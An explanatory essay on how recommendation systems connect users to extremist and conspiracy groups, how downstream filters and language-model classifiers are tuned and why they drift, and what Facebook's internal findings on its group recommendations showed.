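# Recommendation systems that amplify hateful or conspiratorial content: filters, retuning and the evidence on radicalisation

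## How recommendation systems connect users to extremist and conspiracy communities

Recommendation systems are software that chooses which posts, videos, accounts or groups a platform shows to each user, and in what order. Facebook, YouTube, X, TikTok and Instagram all rely on them, because each holds far more material than anyone could look through. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), YouTube wrote that recommendations account for more viewing than either searches or channel subscriptions.

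For more than a decade, researchers, journalists and governments have asked whether recommendation systems lead some people to extremist and conspiracy communities that they would not otherwise have found. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. For example, software may learn from membership records alone that people in a yoga group often join a certain anti-vaccine group, and it will then suggest that group to everyone else in the yoga group. Platforms have mostly kept this kind of learning and added filters after it to remove unwanted suggestions.

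### The pipeline

Companies keep the details of their recommendation systems secret, but most large systems have the same general structure. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, partly from experience, since several of them worked at Meta, Google or Spotify.

A recommendation system starts with a pool of items. On social media, users post these items, and moderators and automated tools remove those that break the platform's rules. When somebody opens the app, a step called candidate generation cuts the pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand that might suit that person. This step has to be fast, so engineers tune it to include too many items rather than too few.

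A ranking model then scores each candidate. The score is mostly a forecast of behaviour, and in simplified form it looks like this:

score = w₁ × P(join) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + … + other signals

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will take a particular action on the item. Each w is a weight that reflects how much the company values that action. The other signals might include the credibility of a source.

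After scoring, the platform may reorder the list so that ten items on one topic do not appear in a row. It may also apply a downstream filter, a rule or classifier that removes or demotes certain items after the model has learned its links. The filter works only as well as it identifies those items. The remaining items appear on a home page, in a panel of videos to watch next or in a row of suggested groups. Repeated recommendations also matter. PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* describes a YouTube experiment that capped recommendations of any one video at eight per viewer, and notes that viewers sometimes respond to a later recommendation.

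The platform records what users do and uses those records as training data. *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Global Partnership on AI, explains the standard method. The model predicts user responses that the company has already recorded, and training adjusts the model to reduce its errors. Engineers test rival versions on separate groups of users and keep the one that best produces the behaviour they want. They have to retrain the model regularly because content and tastes keep changing.

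### Collaborative filtering and embeddings

Recommendation systems link communities mainly through collaborative filtering, which predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of other people. It can therefore connect unrelated subjects that share an audience. YouTube gives the example of a viewer who likes tennis videos and has never watched a jazz video on the site. If other people who like the same tennis videos also enjoy jazz, the system may recommend jazz to this viewer.

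A recommendation system's data can be pictured as a table with a row for every user and a column for every item. A filled cell holds a rating or a trace of behaviour, such as a click or a join. Nearly all the cells are empty, and recommending means guessing what belongs in them. In Netflix's well-known prediction contest, Knott and colleagues note, the table had 480,000 users, 17,770 films and 100 million ratings, which filled a little over 1% of it.

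To predict how a user will respond to an item, recommendation systems usually give every user and every item a list of numbers, called an embedding, then multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A user with the embedding (0.9, 0.1) and an item with (0.8, 0.2) give 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same user and an item with (0.1, 0.9) give only 0.18. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and repeatedly adjusts them until the sums are close to the values in the filled cells. Real embeddings have many more than two entries, and nobody decides in advance what each entry represents.

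An embedding is also a position in space, and two groups are close together when similar people join both. A group that swaps herbal remedies can therefore be next to a group that believes doctors are poisoning children, even though the calculation doesn't use the content of any posts.

Modern systems also use information about content, such as an item's topic, but the topic doesn't show how extreme the item is. Neal Mohan, then YouTube's product chief, said in 2019 that recommendations made after a video did not take into account "any notion of whether that's less or more extreme", according to Gizmodo Australia.

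### Three groups, two rankings

A hypothetical platform with 1,000,000 users is choosing which of two groups to recommend to the 20,000 members of an alternative-health group.

| | Conspiracy group | Cooking group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 5,000 | 200,000 |
| Members shared with the health group | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Share of health-group members who belong | 5% | 30% |
| Share of all users who belong | 0.5% | 20% |
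| Ratio of the two shares | 10 | 1.5 |

If group memberships were unrelated, about 100 health-group members would also be in the conspiracy group and about 4,000 in the cooking group. The actual overlaps are 1,000 and 6,000. So a health-group member is ten times as likely as the average user to be in the conspiracy group, and one and a half times as likely to be in the cooking group.

Rank by raw probability and cooking wins, 30% to 5%. Rank by the ratio, which statisticians call lift, and the conspiracy group wins easily.

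Ranking by lift corrects for popularity, which is a large part of what makes a suggestion feel apt. Ranking by raw probability puts cooking near the top for almost every group on the platform, so the recommendations are hardly personal. YouTube had a similar system in 2008, which ranked videos by popularity and produced one big trending page. Not many people watched the videos on it.

Cosine similarity, a common intermediate measure, divides the overlap by the square root of the product of the two group sizes. That gives 1,000/√(20,000 × 5,000) = 0.100 for the conspiracy group and 6,000/√(20,000 × 200,000) = 0.095 for cooking, nearly a tie. A slightly weaker correction for popularity would put cooking ahead, while a slightly stronger one would widen the conspiracy group's lead. Lift is also unreliable for tiny groups. A group of ten people, two of them in the health group, has a lift of 10,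 the same as the conspiracy group.

The tenfold link is real, and anyone could confirm it by counting the members, so in that sense there is no error to fix. But the count doesn't show why the groups overlap. The members may share a distrust of doctors, or one energetic recruiter may be posting in both groups. The platform also doesn't have to act on the link, and 95% of the health group has not joined the conspiracy group. Somebody chose to rank by the ratio, or chose a training target with much the same effect, and could have chosen differently. These numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles what the researcher Renée DiResta reported from Facebook's group suggestions.

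### The feedback loop

Now suppose the platform ranks by lift and shows the conspiracy group to the 19,000 health-group members who are not yet in it. If 2% of them join, the overlap grows by 380 people, from 1,000 to 1,380, and the conspiracy group grows from 5,000 to 5,380. At the next retraining, 6.9% of health-group members belong to the conspiracy group, against 0.54% of all users, so its lift has risen from 10 to 12.8. The cooking group, which the platform showed to nobody, still has a lift of 1.5. Unless engineers separate the joins that followed a recommendation from the others, the model treats joins caused by the platform's recommendations as evidence of what people like.

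Knott and colleagues describe this loop in general terms. Users mostly pick from what their feeds offer, so a system that learns from those picks learns to offer more of the same. They compare it to a car with slightly misaligned steering, which eventually leaves the road even though the error at any moment is tiny. Engineers' main remedy is exploration, in which the system includes some items without a strong prediction behind them to test how the user responds. This counteracts narrowing but isn't much of a safeguard against extremism, since an exploratory suggestion can be a conspiracy group.

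Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, list several simulations in which recommendations and tastes push each other steadily in one direction. Simulated users drift because a researcher has written a rule for how exposure changes their tastes, so the simulations show that this could happen to real people, but not whether it does. Such a slide is popularly called a rabbit hole, meaning a run of recommendations that grows narrower or more extreme. Stray and colleagues call the evidence for rabbit holes mixed and complain that almost every paper seems to define its terms differently.

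### Engagement and provocative material

So far, the only special feature of conspiracy groups that the argument relies on is who joins them. Another worry is that provocative material has a built-in advantage because of what the ranking formula rewards.

Most recommendation systems optimise largely for engagement, which Stray and colleagues define as behaviour in the ordinary use of a platform that is thought to correlate with value to someone. Examples include clicks, watch time, replies and shares. The correlation is loose, since angry replies count too. Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A soup recipe with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A post accusing doctors of poisoning children, with a 4% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply, scores 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.54. The system therefore ranks the post above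 the recipe, even if most of the replies are objections.

Some research supports the assumption that people react this way. Knott and colleagues review work on users' biases towards moral outrage, posts about political opponents and falsehoods. In the 2024 version of *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues write that optimising for engagement can favour divisive content and that several lines of evidence now tie this to worsening political divisions, a stronger claim than they made two years earlier.

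YouTube has denied that this advantage exists on its site. In 2019, TheWrap reported Mohan as saying that extreme content does not produce more engagement or watch time than other content, and that advertisers avoid it. He called the idea that YouTube deliberately promotes radical videos "purely a myth". The company repeated the denial in its 2021 post, saying that total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months when it demoted salacious and tabloid-type videos. It also said that flat-earth videos outnumber round-earth ones but get far fewer views on average. Gizmodo Australia found the denial strange because Facebook had reported dramatic increases in engagement for posts that came close to breaking its rules.

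The two companies may not be contradicting each other, since watch time on a video site and reactions in a social feed are different things. The weakness in YouTube's answer is that it concerns averages, while a personalised system can recommend a video to the particular viewers it appeals to. YouTube concedes in the same post that borderline content (its name for material that comes close to breaking its rules without doing so) satisfies a very small portion of viewers, and collaborative filtering is good at finding those people. The flat-earth figure is also hard to interpret, because by 2021 YouTube had been demoting such videos for two years.

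Asking people whether they are satisfied does not solve the problem either. YouTube surveys its viewers and trains a model to predict their answers, but it acknowledges in its post that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming the Earth is flat. The company still does not want to recommend that video, so it uses a separate classifier that can override the engagement and satisfaction signals.

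### Extremism, radicalisation and amplification

Extremist content presents another group of people as an enemy, and hostility or violence towards them as justified. Platforms use a narrower category for terrorist and violent extremist content. The member companies of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism all prohibit such content and remove it when they become aware of it, according to the forum's *Content-Sharing Algorithms, Processes, and Positive Interventions Working Group Part 1* (2021). Most disputes about recommendations therefore concern material that the rules allow. Conspiracy content attributes events to the secret plotting of powerful people, without good evidence or despite good evidence to the contrary. It overlaps with extremist content, but plenty of it, such as the claim that the moon landing was faked, threatens nobody.

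Radicalisation is a person's move towards extremist beliefs, or towards supporting or using violence. Polarisation is the widening of divisions across a whole population. Stray and colleagues stress the difference, which affects what evidence is relevant. A survey of average opinion will not detect a few hundred people in a large country joining violent movements, and two parties can come to loathe each other without anyone turning to violence. Experiments that pay people to leave social media for some weeks measure polarisation and provide almost no evidence about radicalisation. Their results on polarisation also conflict, with political divisions narrowing slightly among American participants and a measure of ethnic polarisation rising in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

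Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from a recommendation system, compared with a stated baseline. Choosing that baseline is difficult. In *What Will “Amplification” Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) asked how a judge could decide whether a platform had amplified something, and found that people use the word in three ways. Some mean that an item got more exposure than a different design would have given it. Some mean only that the platform showed the item, which makes every recommendation an amplification because each item on a screen displaces another. Others mean that users saw something they had not asked for, or could not tell why they were seeing it.

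The comparison with a different design is the most useful of these, and Twitter once made it possible by keeping 1% of users on the old chronological timeline when it introduced an algorithmic one in 2016. Researchers could then divide the reach of a set of tweets in the algorithmic group by their reach in the chronological group. But Stray, Thorburn and Bengani argue that a chronological feed is not neutral either, because it favours accounts that post often, has no defence against spam, and can carry a higher proportion of borderline material than a ranked feed. On YouTube, a feed of every new video in order of upload would be useless.

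Another possible baseline for measuring amplification is an item's share of all available content. Stray and colleagues point out that, with this baseline, flooding the platform with copies of a message may lower its measured amplification even as more people see it. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich write in *The Myth of the Algorithm*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that people also disagree about which parts of a platform belong to "the algorithm".

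On the invented platform, the amount of extra exposure depends on the comparison. All 19,000 showings of the conspiracy group are extra compared with making no suggestions, but none are extra compared with last year's system if it also ranked by lift and picked the same group.

### Exposure, consumption and change

Public argument about recommendations tends to conflate what the system recommends, what people then watch or join, and whether their beliefs or conduct change as a result. In the example, 19,000 people were exposed to the recommendation and 380 joined the group, but it is not yet known whether their beliefs changed. Some of the 380 may have held the group's views for years and would have found it through a search. Others may have joined to argue, or never opened the group again.

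Studies that use automated accounts can record what a platform recommends, but not whether the recommendations change anyone's opinions. Browsing histories show what real people watched, and often how they reached it, but not what they thought of it. GIFCT's working group reviewed 11 studies published between 2013 and 2021, and eight suggested that search and recommendation algorithms can amplify extremist content. This majority is weaker evidence than it appears, because nine of the 11 examined the supply of extremist material, meaning what a user could come across, and not what extremists actually consume.

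Experiments on belief are rare. The same review describes one from 2021, in which Wolfowicz and colleagues recruited 96 people who did not use Twitter. One group suppressed the platform's automated suggestions and the other accepted them all. The researchers asked participants how they felt about suicide bombing. They found no direct effect of the algorithm, only an effect in combination with how closed a participant's network had become. An experiment with 96 people could easily miss a modest direct effect.

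Life histories of radicalised people give more direct evidence on whether recommendations change people. Stray and colleagues cite several in which recommendations played some part, alongside chat rooms, friendships, deliberate searches and personal circumstances. A life history can't show what would have happened to that person without the recommendations, but an experiment could estimate their effect across a group. The invented platform could withhold the conspiracy group from a random half of the 19,000 and survey both halves a year later. Only the company can run that test, which is why Knott and colleagues proposed that governments work with platforms to use the platforms' internal experiments to study users' attitudes towards harmful content as well as their engagement.

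## How a downstream filter works and why it needs retuning

Engineers on the invented platform can stop it from suggesting the conspiracy group by adding a filter downstream of the ranking model, without changing the model itself. Adding the filter is fairly easy, but keeping it accurate is hard because it has to tell extremist groups from harmless ones, which the ranking model never needed to do.

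### From a complaint to a classifier

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, looked at how large companies had changed their recommendation systems to serve values such as accuracy and well-being, and found a common three-step pattern. Designers first notice a bad outcome and settle on a concept for it. They then devise a procedure that finds instances of the concept, usually a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled. Finally, they adjust the system to show more or less of whatever the classifier finds.

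Clickbait was one of the earliest cases. Systems optimised for clicks rewarded misleading headlines, so engineers tried simple measures of disappointment, such as how quickly readers came back from a page. These measures missed too much, and companies including Facebook and Flipboard later trained classifiers on headlines that people had labelled as clickbait. Hateful or extremist material is harder to detect because no simple pattern in users' behaviour identifies it and people disagree about how to define it.

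For a filter on groups, reviewers would read a sample of groups and label each one as extremist or not, following written guidelines. Training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. Each score estimates the probability that an item breaks the policy. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the task the same way. Engineers then choose a threshold, and the filter acts on items that score above it.

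According to Stray and colleagues, engineers can make the adjustment at three points. At training, they include the unwanted concept in the ranking model's training objective so that the model learns to avoid it. At launch, they measure how common the unwanted material is under each new version of the system and prefer versions that reduce it. At serving, they remove or demote individual items as the recommendations go out. A downstream filter works at serving, so engineers can switch it on without retraining the ranking model, but the model doesn't learn from it.

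### Blocking, demoting and exempting followers

Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend?*, studied company policies and talked to staff at five large platforms about how they handle material they would rather not recommend but don't want to delete. The strongest measure is to remove an item from the recommendation candidates for everyone. Users then never see it as a suggestion, however far they scroll, but can still reach it through a direct link.

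A milder version blocks the item only for people who don't already follow its source. Reddit's quarantine, for example, hides a forum's posts from the front page and search results for everyone except the forum's subscribers. YouTube makes a similar exception for channel subscribers. Such a filter can keep newcomers from finding the source through recommendations, but it doesn't change what existing followers see, and they may be the people at most risk.

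Demotion lowers an item's score but leaves it among the candidates. Its effect depends on how the other candidates score. In the earlier example, the post accusing doctors of poisoning children scored 0.54 and the soup recipe 0.20. Halving the post's score gives 0.27, which is still higher than the recipe's. The platform would have to cut the post's score by more than 63% to rank the recipe first, and by even more for a user with a stronger predicted interest in the post.

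Platforms can also block a whole topic. Tumblr once returned no results for searches on the tag "#porn", although it allowed users to post pornography and tag it that way. Facebook's filter on political groups took the same approach. A topic block means the company does not have to judge which groups within the topic are dangerous, but it also hides the groups that are not.

### What the threshold decides

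Suppose the invented platform has 1,000,000 groups, 10,000 of them extremist, and its engineers are choosing between two thresholds for a filter that blocks groups for all users. The loose threshold catches 90% of the extremist groups and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The strict one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.3%.

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Extremist groups blocked | 9,000 | 7,000 |
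| Harmless groups blocked | 19,800 | 2,970 |
| Share of blocks that are right | 31% | 70% |
| Extremist groups missed | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Because harmless groups outnumber extremist ones by 99 to 1, more than two thirds of the groups the filter blocks are harmless, even though it wrongly blocks only 2% of all harmless groups. The strict threshold prevents most of these mistakes but lets through three times as many extremist groups. No calculation can settle which threshold is better, because that depends on how bad each kind of error is. A loose threshold is easier to defend when the filter lowers a group's rank than when it deletes the group. Facebook seems to follow this logic. Gillespie reports that it removes posts that score very high on its classifiers and demotes those that score a little lower.

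On real platforms, a larger share of a filter's blocks may be mistaken. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, only about 12% of the loose filter's blocks would be correct. The researchers tested open-source classifiers, a commercial one and GPT-5.1 on these tweets, and found no threshold at which a classifier caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many others. Many false alarms were tweets that used foul or aggressive language without attacking a protected group. Others quoted hateful language without endorsing it.

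The same classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so a platform could have people review the highest-scoring items instead of letting the filter act alone. *HateDay* (2024) estimates that catching more than 80% of hateful tweets would require human review of at least 10% of all tweets, or 37.5 million on the day Tonneau and colleagues sampled. Reviewing groups is more realistic because there are fewer of them. If checking a group takes ten minutes, the 28,800 groups that the loose filter flags would take 4,800 hours, or nearly three people working for a year.

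### Drift

Those figures describe the filter on the day it starts. Suppose a fifth of the extremist groups then change their vocabulary, and the loose filter catches only 30% of those. It still catches 7,200 of the 8,000 groups that haven't changed, but only 600 of the 2,000 that have. The catch rate falls from 90% to 78%, and missed groups rise from 1,000 to 2,200, even though the filter is the same. Engineers could recover some of the loss by lowering the threshold, which would block even more harmless groups, or they could collect and label examples of the new vocabulary and retrain the classifier.

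This decline is called drift, and researchers have measured it in hate speech classifiers. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on how hateful vocabulary changes over time, cites studies that consistently found that accuracy dropped sharply on text written long before or after the training data. Word lists have the same weakness. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (2025) notes that an outdated list misses new slurs and can also flag harmless language.

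Drift is easy to overstate, though. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of hateful posts a model catches with the share of its flags that are right. GPT-4o, an older model, did best, scoring 0.76 on hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022.

Much of that fall probably comes from a change in the sample. One small model scored zero on hateful posts in every year, as it would if it labelled every post harmless. If so, its scores on the harmless posts imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but under a third of the 2022 one. F1 falls when hateful posts become rarer, even if the classifier is as good as before. On these assumptions, GPT-4o flagged about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while its rate of false flags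 rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

A second test by Di Bonaventura and colleagues isolates the effect of new words. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word that left the sentence's meaning unchanged. Six of the 20 models classified more than 10% of the sentences differently after the replacement, and GPT-4o did so for 9%.

### Why the work never finishes

Retuning means changing a filter's labels, keywords, classifier or threshold after it has gone into use. Filters need it partly because vocabulary changes, but a more basic reason is that blocking the conspiracy group leaves its tenfold link with the health group in the ranking model. If the filter fails for a day, the conspiracy group returns to the top of the list.

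When the filter blocks a group, the next-closest group also takes its place. Imagine a second anti-vaccine group with 3,000 members, 480 of whom are in the health group. Chance would give 60, so its lift is 8, far above the cooking group's 1.5. Once the filter blocks the first anti-vaccine group, the system recommends the second, then the third once the second is blocked too. A filter that works from a list of known groups will always be behind. To keep up, it has to recognise the whole neighbourhood of related groups, including those no reviewer has looked at.

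When a group changes its name and starts using code words, its position in the ranking model barely moves because its members stay the same. The text classifier, however, now receives quite different words as input, so the filter can miss the group while the ranking model continues to recommend it.

New conspiracy theories create a similar gap. The ranking model can start recommending a new community well before the classifier can filter it, because ranking requires only a record of who joined what, which the platform collects automatically. To train the classifier, somebody must first notice the theory, decide whether it falls under the policy, write guidelines and label examples.

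Companies also change their own rules. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one such change at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform also known as RedNote. They took 50,000 posts from a category the company calls male-female opposition, which covers hostility between the sexes, and had moderators label them under an original policy and a revised one. The revision changed the labels of 10,000 posts. A classifier trained for the task had an average precision (the share of its decisions for a given label that are right) of 77% under the original policy and 65% under the revised one.

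Retraining the filter on new labels is the obvious fix, but someone has to produce those labels. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who work at Spotify, notes that relabelling old data when guidelines change is often impractical. A training set can then contain decisions made under several versions of the rules.

### The costs, and who bears them

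Labelling and expert review are the most visible expenses, but delay may matter more. Stray and colleagues call current practice "fundamentally reactive", because companies deal with problems one at a time, often after the problems have become widespread. User research, new metrics, labelled data and training take "months if not years". A solution can also create a problem that is harder to measure. In their example, a company that switches from optimising for clicks to optimising for time spent in the app may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

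Their sharpest criticism concerns the identification step, because a filter exists only for problems that somebody at the company has noticed. This favours problems that affect designers and the people they know, as well as the designers' own moral views. Tonneau and colleagues found a pattern across languages that fits this worry. They simulated a system in which classifiers rank tweets and people review the top of the list, using the numbers of moderators that Twitter had reported. English, French and German users would have seen meaningfully less hate, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained effectively unmoderated. Part of the gap came from the classifiers, which did particularly badly in non-European languages, and part from staffing. Money was not an absolute barrier, since preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets in English cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue in the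 simulation.

Harmless groups whose posts are demoted by mistake often don't know it, because a demoted post just seems unpopular, while a deleted one is visibly missing. Gillespie argues that this secrecy feeds suspicion among sex workers, video makers and conservative commentators, who can neither prove nor rule out that a platform is demoting them. Even a willing company would struggle to report the effect, since demotion, like amplification, has to be measured against a baseline. The European Union's Digital Services Act now restricts secret demotion, with limited exceptions. Macdonald and Vaughan argue in *Moderating borderline content while respecting fundamental values* that platforms need to define clearly what they may restrict, so that users have fair warning. Clear definitions are hard to reconcile with the flexibility that makes these measures attractive to companies.

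Filters still have advantages. Engineers can aim one at a particular problem, deploy it quickly and reverse it if it goes wrong. The content stays up, so a group blocked by mistake still exists and only misses out on some new members. *Remove or Reduce?*, an episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics, presents an argument from international human rights law that platforms should often demote harmful posts instead of removing them. A filter also interrupts the feedback loop, since nobody can join a group through a suggestion that never appears.

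Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave another reason in 2018 for demoting such material instead of banning it. He wrote that engagement surges near the limit of the rules wherever the company sets that limit. Stricter rules would therefore only move the surge, whereas demotion removes the reward for approaching the limit. Gillespie doubts that people's tastes work this way, and notes that the theory lets Facebook act responsibly without admitting that it is responsible for the problem. He also points to less noble motives, since demotion attracts fewer accusations of censorship than removal and lets a platform keep earning money from people who seek the material out. His deeper objection is that a filter leaves in place a system built to spread content and makes only marginal corrections to it. Changing what the ranking model optimises would address that objection more directly.

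### Language models as filter classifiers

Since 2025, much of the research on filters has tried to use language models to turn a written policy into a working filter more quickly. A company gives a language model the policy and an item, and the model returns a label, so the company doesn't have to train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples. When the policy changes, someone edits the text given to the model. Palla and colleagues call this approach policy-as-prompt. It makes retuning faster and reduces the labelling required.

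The best evidence on accuracy comes from the social network Bluesky. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts by hand and judged 27 of them unsafe. Gemini 3.5, given the full policy, caught 67% of the unsafe posts, and 55% of its flags were right. Bluesky's own software and moderators made no false flags but caught only 12%. The number of unsafe posts is small, and Bluesky's labels cover nudity, gore and rudeness as well as intolerance and threats, so the result doesn't show how well the model would find extremist groups. It does show that a written policy can be enough for a model to find many posts that an existing system misses. Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy helped, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged.

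For subtler material, a written policy may not be enough. In the test by Lu and colleagues, a language model given only the policy reached an average precision of about 50% before the rules changed and 46% afterwards. Their own method uses a library of 40,000 past cases. Software finds the 16 cases most similar to a new post and labels the post by a vote among those that are similar enough. After a policy change, nobody has to retrain a model, but moderators still have to decide how the new rules apply to old cases and relabel the ones affected. The method's precision was 85% before the change and 83% after it.

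Speed and price limit where a company can use large models. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 label 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents each. At that price, labelling the 375 million public tweets from one day in 2022 would cost $4.6 million. Filtering groups is much cheaper. Labelling a million groups would cost about $12,000 if the model needed only one post-sized description of each, though a careful check would have to cover many posts per group.

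OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that label content according to a supplied policy, describes a common compromise. The company uses small, fast classifiers to select items for a larger model to assess. This reduces the computation needed, but it can reintroduce drift. If the small classifier doesn't detect a new code word, the post never reaches the larger model, which might have recognised it.

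Smaller models that read a policy could remove the need for that first screen. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a model that is about 1% of the size of the largest ones and returns a label in under 200 milliseconds. They showed it the same texts under contradictory policies, so that it could label them correctly only by following the policy it was given. It scored an F1 of 0.91 on their own hate speech test, against 0.87 for GPT-4o, and the two tied at 0.84 on an outside benchmark. Both lead authors work for Zentropi, the company behind the model, and the team tested it only in English. Such scores also need caution because Tonneau and colleagues found that classifiers that do well on curated test sets did much worse on a representative day of tweets.

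OpenAI acknowledges in its report that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform its policy-reading models. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends those models when developers have too few examples to train a classifier, or when quality matters more than speed. Examples of a new conspiracy theory are scarce at first, so a platform could use a policy-reading model in the first weeks and train a cheaper classifier once it has enough of them.

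Other problems remain, and some may get worse. Palla and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,115 playlist requests from users of a music service. Two versions of the same policy, one with altered punctuation and one with tighter phrasing, were both about 79% accurate overall but produced different decisions on individual requests. An edit that nobody regards as a policy change can therefore affect which groups a filter blocks. It is also hard to tell whether a wrong decision comes from the policy, its wording or the model. Palla and colleagues recommend recording every change to the prompt and the reasons for it.

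A model that reads posts more accurately still can't settle disputes about what the rules mean. Majumdar and colleagues found that two models given the same Bluesky policy often disagreed about whether a post was rude or acceptable. When two of the researchers reviewed those posts, they agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time. Chakrabarti and colleagues avoided such disputes by using only policies that produce consistent labels, and they left out any rule that requires judging whether a claim is true or what its author intended. Identifying conspiracy theories requires those judgements, so before such a model could filter a new one, someone at the platform would have to decide that the theory is false and write that into the policy.

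## Facebook's group recommendations and the filter on political groups

Facebook's group recommendations linked conspiracy communities to each other, and filters only partly stopped this. DiResta came across the links while tracking anti-vaccine activists, who used Facebook groups to organise against a vaccination bill in California. In Marketplace's *Facebook shouldn’t be surprised its groups were overrun with conspiracies* (2021), she says that in 2016 Facebook was recommending new conspiracy communities to people interested in other ones. She compared the system to a correlation matrix, a table showing which interests tend to go together.

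In a 2018 Frontline interview, Renee DiResta gave the example of a system that recommends Pizzagate (a false story about a child-abuse ring in a Washington pizzeria) to people who believe in chemtrails (chemicals supposedly sprayed from aircraft). She received Pizzagate suggestions herself before she had heard of the story.

People with no interest in conspiracies received such suggestions too. Parents in groups about organic food or attachment parenting resembled the mothers in anti-vaccine groups, so Facebook suggested those groups to them. DiResta (2018) notes in *Of Virality and Viruses* that activists also bought advertisements aimed at new parents and pregnant women, and that a Facebook search for "vaccine" returned almost only anti-vaccine results.

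DiResta could see that an anti-vaccine group was growing, but only Facebook had the records showing whether its new members had come through a suggestion, a search or an advertisement.

### The 64% figure

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, a Wall Street Journal article (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), describes a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook. Lee found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups, where a small number of hyperactive users had outsized influence. Her presentation stated that "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools", mainly the features Groups You Should Join and Discover.

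This number appears in almost every later account of Facebook's groups, often slightly altered. DiResta, for example, told Marketplace it was 64% of the people who joined. Lee counted joins, so somebody who joined ten groups counted ten times, which could matter a good deal if hyperactive users did much of the joining. The presentation was about Germany, and although other employees told Horwitz and Seetharaman that the problem was not unique to that country, their article includes no figure for anywhere else and no explanation of how Lee decided which groups were extremist.

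The programmer Steven Wittens raised a more basic objection in *On Witchcraft*, a polemical essay hostile to most talk of online disinformation. He points out that people confuse two probabilities. Lee's figure is the probability that someone who joined an extremist group did so after a recommendation. Most readers want to know the probability that someone who receives a recommendation joins an extremist group.

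Lee's 64% is a share of the joins to extremist groups, so it can't be used to work out how often a suggestion led to a join. Suppose people join such groups 10,000 times in a month, 6,400 of them after a suggestion. The figure would be 64% whether Facebook had shown those suggestions 64,000 times, with one in ten leading to a join, or 64 million times, with one in ten thousand doing so. It also doesn't measure how many of the new members changed their beliefs.

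Wittens also asks what share of joins to ordinary groups, such as gardening groups, came from suggestions, a figure Horwitz and Seetharaman do not give. If it was also 64%, then this was how people generally found groups on Facebook, and the tools did not favour extremists. A share of 30% would mean that extremist groups depended unusually heavily on Facebook's suggestions.

Wittens goes too far when he concludes that the value of the number "doesn't really matter". It shows that Facebook was sending members to extremist groups, although the comparison with gardening groups is needed to show that the tools favoured them. By Lee's count, nearly two thirds of joins to these groups came through a channel that the company controlled and could have closed. Some of those people would have found the groups anyway, but even if half of them had, closing the channel would have cut joins by 32%, a large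 reduction.

*Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020) was Facebook's reply, published the day after the article appeared. In it, Guy Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, accused the Journal of wilfully ignoring the measures Facebook had taken. He wrote that Facebook had stopped recommending groups that repeatedly shared content that broke its rules or that fact-checkers had rated false. He did not mention the 64% figure.

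His list of measures doesn't address one of the article's more specific claims. According to Horwitz and Seetharaman, employees had tried to build a classifier for "hyperpolarized" content, and negative reviews from the policy team, led by Joel Kaplan, ended the effort. Another proposal would have widened the range of groups Facebook suggested. The team behind it warned in 2018 that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to take a moral stance. Kaplan said he had approved some changes and was trying to bring discipline to the vetting of others.

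### Carol's first three weeks

In 2019 Facebook researchers ran a more direct test of what the company recommended. They created an account for a fictional conservative American, Carol Smith, and used it to follow a few mainstream pages, including those of Fox News, Donald Trump and Melania Trump. The results became public in 2021 through Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied thousands of internal documents and filed complaints with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

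CBS News' *Internal Facebook documents detail how misinformation spreads to users* reports that Facebook recommended polarising content to Carol within a day and conspiracy content the day after. In less than a week it suggested QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of powerful child abusers. By the second week her News Feed was largely misleading or false content, and in the third week the researchers described an "intensifying mix" of misinformation, polarising memes and conspiracy material.

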